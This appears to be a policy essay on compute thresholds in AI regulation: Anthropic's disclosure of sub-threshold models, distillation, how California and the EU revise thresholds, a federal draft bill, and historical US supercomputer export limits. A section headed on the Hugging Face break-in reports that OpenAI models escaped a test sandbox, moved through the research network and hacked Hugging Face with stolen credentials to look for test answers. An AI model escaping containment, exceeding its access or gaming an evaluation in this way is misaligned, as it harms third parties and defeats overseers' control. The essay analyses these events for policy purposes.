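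Raising the threshold is the more direct remedy. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would have cut the number of covered models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list from 33 to two, and the number of developers from 12 to two. The higher threshold would have covered no models from OpenAI or Google.

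## Capable models trained below the compute threshold

A higher compute threshold gives regulators fewer models to examine, but it also exempts more capable ones. According to Anthropic, the American threshold of 10^26 operations was already exempting some of the company's own frontier models by 2026.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same in a post that day, December 4, and added that many of the models took far fewer. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. California's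 SB 53 also counts post-training, so the figures are at least roughly comparable with the law's threshold.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, also reports a forecast that even a developer that put no limit on the pace of its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But a compute threshold applies to the operations behind one model, and exploratory experiments don't count toward it.

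Nobody outside Anthropic can check the disclosure. It makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company gets more out of its computing than its rivals do, but it also makes regulation more likely. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the lower threshold Anthropic now supports, 10^25, might affect it more than most other developers, and that publishing the information puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A company trying to avoid regulation would have kept quiet, so the statement is probably true, though limited.

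Anthropic's account is limited evidence because the company named no models and gave no exact compute totals. The models could have used 90 percent of the threshold or only 5 percent. A slightly lower threshold would cover a model at 90 percent, but covering one at 5 percent would require a twentyfold cut. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, which suggests that at least some of them fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

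### Whether the largest models are still above the threshold

Anthropic's models come in several sizes, from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to the largest, Fable and Mythos, so most of the year's releases could fall below 10^26 operations while the largest stayed above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the LessWrong thread, guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 took less.

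Mythos's price gives some indication of its training compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that the price, about five times that of Anthropic's earlier models, suggests that Mythos is about five times larger. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with five times the parameters and the same data uses five times the compute, so Mythos would exceed 10^26 FLOP if the earlier model used more than 2 × 10^25. If Anthropic also increased the data fivefold, compute rose 25-fold, and Mythos would exceed 10^26 if the earlier model used more than 4 × 10^24. However, prices also reflect profit margins and scarcity, so they are a loose guide to size.

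Nesov's estimate of the compute used to train the Opus 4 models depends heavily on the assumed number format. Nesov first assumed a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, on about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. The new guess is about 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, at which each chip does half as many operations per second. The smaller number of chips and the change of format each halve the estimate, so for the same training time it falls to 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

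If Nesov is right, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models but not the next size down. The capability gap between the two sizes can close quickly. On AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September 2026. That was below Fable 5.2's 179.4 but above the 174.6 of Fable 5.1, a larger model released the month before.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in went unreported

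In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so it could measure the models' full ability. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials and other methods.

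The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. Accounts differ on whether a third model took part.

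SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. A developer must notify the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but KQED reports that the incident must have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly puts the financial threshold at more than $1 billion in damage. KQED adds that the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. The state also concluded that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

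McCandlish instead blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone for leaving the incident outside the rules, according to IT之家. But he also says that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his explanation must rest on someone else's information, perhaps the state's. California published a review of its AI safety laws in November. The headline proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include broader incident reporting but no change to the compute threshold. These proposals fit the news accounts better than they fit McCandlish's explanation, though they don't rule out that the models were also below 10^26.

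Both explanations can be true, because a developer must report an incident only if it meets every condition in the law. But the definition of an incident mattered more here than the compute threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no report of damage anywhere near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if both models had used 10^27 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would not have created that duty either, unless the legislature had also widened the definition.

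In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These changes would leave the compute threshold in place, so SB 53 would still not have covered the incident if GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

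Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. But that bill could have applied to the incident only if at least one of the OpenAI models exceeded both its compute and cost thresholds.

Despite the gap in SB 53, California sued OpenAI on November 16 over 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its models, including the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). But a lawsuit four months later does not replace a report within 15 days, and the state learned of the break-in because the companies chose to disclose it.

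The incident is therefore weak evidence that the compute threshold is too high, and much better evidence that a law can cover the right company and still miss what its models do.

### Better training methods

The efficiency estimates discussed earlier, such as Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual gain, imply that capable models will keep falling below a fixed compute threshold. The pretraining losses Kaplan published for each Claude model show this within one company. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and Opus 5.5, which belongs to a smaller class, reached 0.243 that September.

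Nesov attributes the improvement to new pretraining methods that help about as much as tripling the compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov also guesses, a developer with these methods would need about 10^26 to match it. At the central sixfold rate, the requirement would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Training a model as capable as one Anthropic released in June 2026 would then take well below the American threshold but still more than the European one.

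Reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing pretraining loss at all. The figures below come from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within each company. Scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. But the pattern within each company is clear. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, which is roughly a year of progress, since the best score on Epoch AI's similar index has risen by about 14 points a year. GPT-4.5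 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite a clearly better loss.

These comparisons prove that capability no longer tracks pretraining compute. They don't prove this for total training compute, which includes reinforcement learning under both SB 53 and the Commission's approach. The difference matters more as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing page of notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that capability growth roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and at Anthropic only in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning was the cause in both cases. If that is right, some of the recent gains required operations that can be counted, but that a threshold ignoring post-training would have missed.

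### Distillation

A worked example shows how much computing distillation can keep out of a small model's total.

Suppose a company has a trillion-parameter model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and wants to pass some of its skill to a 30-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
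| Pretraining the small model on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Generating 200 billion tokens with the large model | 4 × 10^23 |
| Training the small model on those tokens | 3.6 × 10^22 |

The Commission would count all three steps, for a total of about 3.1 × 10^24. SB 53's text does not mention synthetic data, and without that step the total is about 2.7 × 10^24. Both totals are below a third of the European threshold. The run that produced the small model's teacher was about a hundred times larger, but neither rule counts it toward the small model's total.

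A small model learns varying amounts from its teacher and usually stays somewhat weaker. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed a model trained with eleven times as much compute, learned partly from larger Qwen3 models, so distillation accounts for part of that elevenfold gain. Nesov suspects that Anthropic also uses distillation, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos 5.

Distillation weakens a threshold by letting developers pass on a large model's capabilities to smaller models trained on its answers. Someone must first train the large model, and that run probably crosses the threshold. The law therefore covers the large model but not the smaller ones, including any that other companies train.

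### More computing when answering

A user can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason longer or try a task many times. This computation doesn't count toward a threshold, because it doesn't update the model's parameters.

Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to check, as it is in hacking. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into a system in 5 percent of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

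1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

which is 40 percent for 10 attempts and over 99 percent for 100. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. But an evaluation that gives the model one attempt will still understate what a patient user can do with it.

OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o partly because it reasons at length before answering, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning. The extra training and the longer answers work together, so they can't be treated as fully separate causes, and we can't tell from the AECI scores how much each contributed.

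Adding this computing to the count would not fix the threshold, because a dangerous use of a model can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Suppose, with two made-up figures, that each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face took 2,000 tokens and that the model used 100 billion parameters for each token. The whole attack would then have taken about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold.

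### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a first filter, and never expected it to separate dangerous models from safe ones. On this view, missing some capable models below the threshold is a known drawback of a filter that is easy to apply, and a harmless model above it only has to be tested.

Later testing can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below it, so that error remains. A first filter should therefore cover too much rather than too little, but 10^26 was high from the beginning, since no model on the market exceeded it when the US government first adopted it.

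Suppose developers release 40 large models in a year and ten of them have a dangerous ability. A threshold of 10^26 flags eight models, five of them dangerous, while a threshold of 10^25 flags 25, nine of them dangerous. The lower threshold finds four more dangerous models but requires 17 more tests. At $1 million a test, that is $4.25 million for each additional dangerous model, which seems cheap if the harm could exceed $1 billion. These numbers are invented, but the lower threshold would still be worthwhile if testing cost many times more.

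Anthropic disclosed that "most" of its 2026 models were below the 10^26 compute threshold, but a threshold ought to exempt small models like Haiku. To judge how well it works in practice, we would need to know how many of the models that advanced the frontier were also below it, and Anthropic said only that some were.

The disclosure undermines the scaling-law argument for the filter. Better methods have changed how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, and a regulator could in principle correct for that by lowering the threshold regularly. It is harder to correct for reinforcement learning, which has made loss a less reliable guide to performance. The research organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability show no equivalent acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic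 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A regulator who adjusted a compute threshold to keep pretraining loss constant could still badly misjudge capability.

Other measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to limit how fast they advance. Kaplan objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. Capability scores are harder to manipulate, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it. But they are available only after training, so compute still looks like the most practical trigger for duties that apply earlier, such as guarding against theft.

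The compute threshold also still separates a small group of developers from everyone else. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 7.5 × 10^25 operations takes about 88 days on 25,000 H100s. Even a run of 10^25 operations takes more than three months on 3,000 H100s. Few organisations can do either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many new methods help large runs most. A developer confined to small runs therefore gains less from them.

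So far, capable models trained below the compute threshold have only modestly weakened its ability to identify companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers. One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make a company with sufficient revenue a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework even if most of its models are below the threshold. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies, given the reported figure of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic does if Nesov is right about Fable and Mythos. The threshold is more vulnerable where duties attach to individual models, such as the report on each new release, and where a company has never trained a model above it. If Kaplan's forecast is correct, a new company could reach the frontier without legally becoming a frontier developer.

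The LessWrong poster, backslashN, worries more about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a dangerous model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, monitors have to watch smaller clusters, and there are many more of those. Nesov replies that whether this is a problem depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that matching Fable 5 probably still takes about 10^26 operations. That may be true for now, but one new set of methods can cut the requirement threefold, which would bring it below 10^26.

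The argument that compute thresholds serve as a first filter therefore supports using compute as a measure more than it supports fixing the number at 10^26. It also depends on regulators having a way to reach capable models that the filter misses. The European Commission can designate models below 10^25, but it must first find out that such a model exists, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission.

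## How legislatures and agencies revise thresholds

A legislature that writes a threshold into law can let an agency change it later, ask an agency for advice, or keep the decision for itself. The European Union has given its executive the most freedom. California twice drafted a similar power for a state body but settled on an annual report to the Legislature. Congress has not adopted a threshold, and much of the debate there in late 2026 is over whether to start at 10^26 or 10^25.

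### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself under a power granted by an existing law. It can do so when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it doesn't have to rely on compute alone.

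Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The act doesn't need their approval and they can't amend it, but an objection from either one blocks it. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 1, 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

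Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold, which was still 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission's 2025 guidelines clarified what providers must count toward the total but did not change the threshold. A delegated act adopted that December would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if the Parliament or the Council extended the period for objections.

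The Commission can also designate individual models that the 10^25 threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex lists what it should weigh, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

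A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider wants the exemption and holds most of the evidence, so good cases should reach the Commission. Designating models below the threshold works less well, because a provider gains nothing by drawing attention to a dangerous model. The Commission may find widely sold models through expert alerts and user numbers, but these would do little to reveal a model that a company uses only internally. Case-by-case decisions are therefore probably better at exempting models the threshold wrongly covers than at adding those it misses.

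### From regulation to recommendations in California

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made California's Government Operations Agency responsible for revising the compute thresholds. The agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with a new board approving each regulation before it took effect, according to the summary in LegiPlex, a database of bills. Under the text archived by AGORA, if the agency missed the deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted, so a delay would have left an outdated threshold rather than none.

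In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The bill he vetoed had a stronger procedure for keeping pace than the law he signed a year later.

The July 2025 draft of California's AI law, SB 53, would have applied the 10^26 threshold until January 1, 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that month. From then on, the state's Attorney General would have defined a "large developer" by regulation and updated the definition annually.

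The draft listed five things for the Attorney General to consider: similar thresholds in federal law or international standards; the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments; whether developers could tell before training that the rules would apply to them; whether the test was simple; and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Compute does well on predictability and simplicity but worse on verification, because outside estimates of training compute are often off by a factor of two or more.

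The Attorney General could have covered only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

By September, legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to decide whom the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One possible concern is that the Attorney General also enforces the law, so the same office would have both set its scope and filed lawsuits under it.

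The Legislature instead required the Department of Technology to report annually on any changes needed to the law's definitions of covered models and companies, so its recommendations can cover both the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. The Governor of California (2025) says the recommendations draw on input from many stakeholders, technological developments and international standards. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

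The Attorney General's first regulation would have been due on that date. Now only advice is due, and the Legislature is free to ignore it. If legislators agree with the advice, they could pass a bill in autumn 2027, and an ordinary California statute would take effect on January 1, 2028. An earlier change would require an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote.

California's legislators can move quickly once they have a text. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the main provisions of SB 53 on July 9, 2025, and Newsom signed the law 82 days later. But the text came from a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and the group did not report until June 2025. The new law took effect about fifteen months after the veto.

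The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, returns to delegation and would empower a commission to adjust the threshold. Its criteria for a covered company include training above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

Any change in California would reach New York and Illinois only slowly, because they adopted its definitions in their own laws and their legislatures would have to act too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

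### What California recommended in November 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required the agency to cover at least four topics: independent verifiers stationed inside the large developers, outside checks on the developers' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a broader definition of the incidents developers must report. The order did not list the compute threshold or the revenue threshold among them.

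The recommendations came out on November 18. The summary from the Governor of California gives no new compute or revenue figure, but it proposes that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing through training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

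Read literally, "all AI companies" means that the baseline duties would have no threshold and only heavier duties might keep one. Independent testing at every stage would then apply to start-ups that SB 53 deliberately left out. The panel may have meant something narrower, since Newsom's order asked about verifiers for "all large frontier developers". Legislators will have to choose between these readings when they write a bill, and their choice will affect coverage more than a tenfold change in the compute threshold would.

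They may have to choose soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first report on definitions is due the same month. The department belongs to the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the November recommendations, so a single bill could combine the report's definitions with the recommendations.

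### The federal dispute over 10^25

A confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it had been advocating the same proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post summarizing the coverage.

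The draft would require more of developers than SB 53 does. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Covered developers would face more than a duty to publish documents, so the choice of threshold matters more.

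The argument for Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is that the 10^26 threshold no longer covers some models, including most of the company's own 2026 releases. The efficiency estimates allow a rough check. At the central estimate of sixfold improvement a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in early December 2026. A threshold of 10^25 would then correspond to almost the same level of capability that California's legislators originally chose. At the low estimate of twofold a year, matching that model would take 4.4 × 10^25 operations, so Anthropic's proposal would be stricter than the original threshold.

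David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the bill's 10^25-FLOP threshold the day after Politico's report. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He criticized the threshold again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. Sacks said that the leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

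The hundredfold gap matches the reported figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't hold for all frontier models. Any Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and some of those models advanced the frontier in 2026.

Sacks's "eventually" is better supported. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million at 40 percent utilization. After five years of price declines at the central rate, it would cost about $4.3 million, which many start-ups could afford. His point about costs is also sound as arithmetic. If evaluations and paperwork cost $3 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 6 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million and 0.03 percent for one with $10 billion.

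Limiting the rule to large developers would address most of this objection. Under California's $500 million revenue threshold, a start-up could train any number of models above 10^25 without taking on the heavier duties until its revenue passed that level, and no covered company in the example would pay more than 0.6 percent of its revenue. Sacks is right about where the rule would lead if the duties depend on compute alone, so the bill's definition of a developer matters at least as much as the number he objects to.

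A revenue condition would address only part of his objection. By 2031, a bank or retailer with $500 million in sales could train a model above the threshold for less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, and would then have to bring in evaluators for a system far behind the frontier. A minimum level of AI spending, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would exempt such companies. As a third solution, California's July 2025 draft let an official change the threshold but not apply it to small developers.

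Under any of these conditions, a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply would escape the heavier duties. The legislature anticipated this in SB 53's findings, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A 10^25 threshold with a developer condition still seems the better starting point, because it covers capable models from the companies most able to build them and exempts start-ups. Without such a condition, Sacks's objection would get stronger every year.

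### How far a threshold moves during a revision

The table shows the factor by which the effective compute of a model just below a fixed threshold rises during the delay in each procedure above. It uses low, central and high rates of efficiency growth (factors of 2, 6 and 20 a year).

| Delay | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (EU objection period) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Six months (EU objection period, extended) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
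| One year (one annual review) | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Two years (one California legislative session) | 4 | 36 | 400 |

The drift between annual reviews is probably about sixfold, which is nearly four-fifths of the gap between the American and European thresholds on a logarithmic scale. Over a two-year legislative session, it would be about 36-fold, or more than one and a half times that gap.

Cutting a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for 1.3 years of drift at the central rate, 3.3 years at the low rate and nine months at the high rate. If Congress took two years to pass Anthropic's bill, the new threshold would probably be out of date by SB 53's standard before it applied to anyone.

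Although California's review is annual, the evidence behind each threshold would be more than two years old before the next threshold could take effect. The department gathers evidence in 2026 and reports in January 2027. A statute based on that report would take effect in January 2028 and stand until at least January 2029. By then, the drift at the central rate would exceed 36-fold. Regulations under the Attorney General's power could each have taken effect a year earlier, which would have reduced that drift by a factor of six.

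The Commission has the fastest procedure on paper, but how long its threshold goes unchanged depends on when it chooses to act. Between August 2024 and early December 2026, the effective compute of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP rose about fivefold at the low rate and 67-fold at the central rate, and a three-month objection period accounts for very little of that increase.

The delay looks less serious if the aim is to raise the threshold in step with the largest models. The largest publicly reported training run only about doubled between Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations in February 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 in 2026. That is slower than the roughly fourfold annual growth Heim and Koessler reported. If the figures for these two runs are roughly right, an annual review would have been frequent enough to keep up.

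Even with faster procedures, officials would not know how far to move the threshold. After one year, the low and high rates imply new thresholds of 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24, a tenfold range. To narrow it, an agency needs to know how much compute recent models took to train. SB 53 requires developers to report each new model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but not its training compute, and models below 10^26 need no report. The Commission is better placed, because most providers of general-purpose models must record each model's training compute and hand over the figure on request, even for models far below 10^25. California's Department of Technology has to rely on outside estimates and on what companies volunteer, such as Anthropic's disclosure four weeks before the first report was due.

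## What happened to export thresholds for fast computers

From the early 1990s, the US government required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, which might have used them to design weapons or break codes. It raised the limit almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, but ordinary commercial computers kept catching up with it.

### The limits from 1991 to 2006

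The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations per second. The formula used only a computer's hardware: the speed of its processors, the length of the numbers they handled and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moved inside the machine. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains that the formula was a rough guide to raw speed, so that officials could quickly pick out the sales that needed a closer look.

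| Date | Limit | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 |
| February 2000, after two increases | 20,000 MTOPS | 2.9 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
| February 2006 (announced) | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

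The first two limits, taken from Goodman and colleagues, defined a supercomputer for all destinations, with stricter safeguards for riskier buyers. From 1996 on, the limits shown applied to civilian buyers in "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The 1996 limit comes from *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most of the later figures come from official notices published with a White House (2006) announcement, but the January 2002 increase comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

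The limit rose by a factor of 974 from June 1991 to January 2002, or about 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months. From 1996 on, when the limit applied to the same group of buyers throughout, it rose about 1.7-fold a year.

Processor clock rates rose more slowly than the export limit. Goodman and colleagues report an increase from 20 megahertz in 1989 to between 200 and 300 in 1995, or about 1.5-fold a year. But processors also did more in each clock cycle, and manufacturers put more of them into each computer. By Nordhaus's measure, which includes these gains, the number of operations a dollar bought grew about 1.8-fold a year from 1990 to 2002, close to the growth of the export limit.

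The last increases in the threshold came more from the number of processors per computer than from their speed. Officials set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS just above the 26,000 they expected from an eight-processor computer, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reported that they based the later limit of 190,000 mainly on computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By these figures, the number of processors quadrupled, while each processor became only about 1.8 times as fast, going from about 3,250 MTOPS to 5,900.

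The limit for civilian buyers rose unevenly. It stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 until July 1999, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years. By autumn 2000, the industry expected to sell a single mass-market processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS, almost as fast as the most powerful computer a Chinese company could buy without a licence in 1996.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues argued that an export limit makes sense only if some important military work needs a very fast computer, some hostile country is able to do that work, and governments can keep that country from getting such computers. They derived a range for the limit from the first and third conditions.

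The bottom of the range, or floor, is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can get despite export controls, either by building it or by buying one that nobody can track. The study considered computers hard to track if they were small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers by dealers. In mid-1995, its main examples were multiprocessor machines from Cray and Silicon Graphics. A buyer could get a basic version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add processors without the manufacturer's help. The study assumed that such models became uncontrollable about two years after their release, when owners began to resell them.

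To find the top of the range, or ceiling, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer on which they could do a particular military job, then looked up its rating. A limit above that rating would let a hostile country buy a computer powerful enough for the job. The ceiling is therefore the rating needed for the least demanding job that requires a computer rated above the floor.

The study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It found that one group of military uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS and that another, including weather forecasting for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. The government could therefore choose any limit between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 without giving up much. It chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3, and computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

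For military buyers in the same countries, the government chose 2,000 MTOPS, well below the floor. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at that figure. GAO also criticised the study behind the floor for assuming that computers would leak to hostile countries without measuring how many did, and for being vague about how many sales made a model untraceable, with a range from about 200 to several thousand. GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers without restrictions, so the floor depended largely on a judgement about how well the United States could track its own exports.

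### When the floor passed the ceiling

Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, above both the 7,000 limit and the start of the first group of military uses. When that happens, a government can no longer protect those uses by controlling hardware and has to move the limit towards the next group. The method fails altogether once no important use remains above the floor.

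The researchers thought this had already happened for much military work. Many of the research and design tasks in their data needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and a country could design a basic nuclear weapon on computers whose export nobody could control. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly difficult to identify extremely important uses that hostile countries were likely to pursue and that export controls could still seriously delay.

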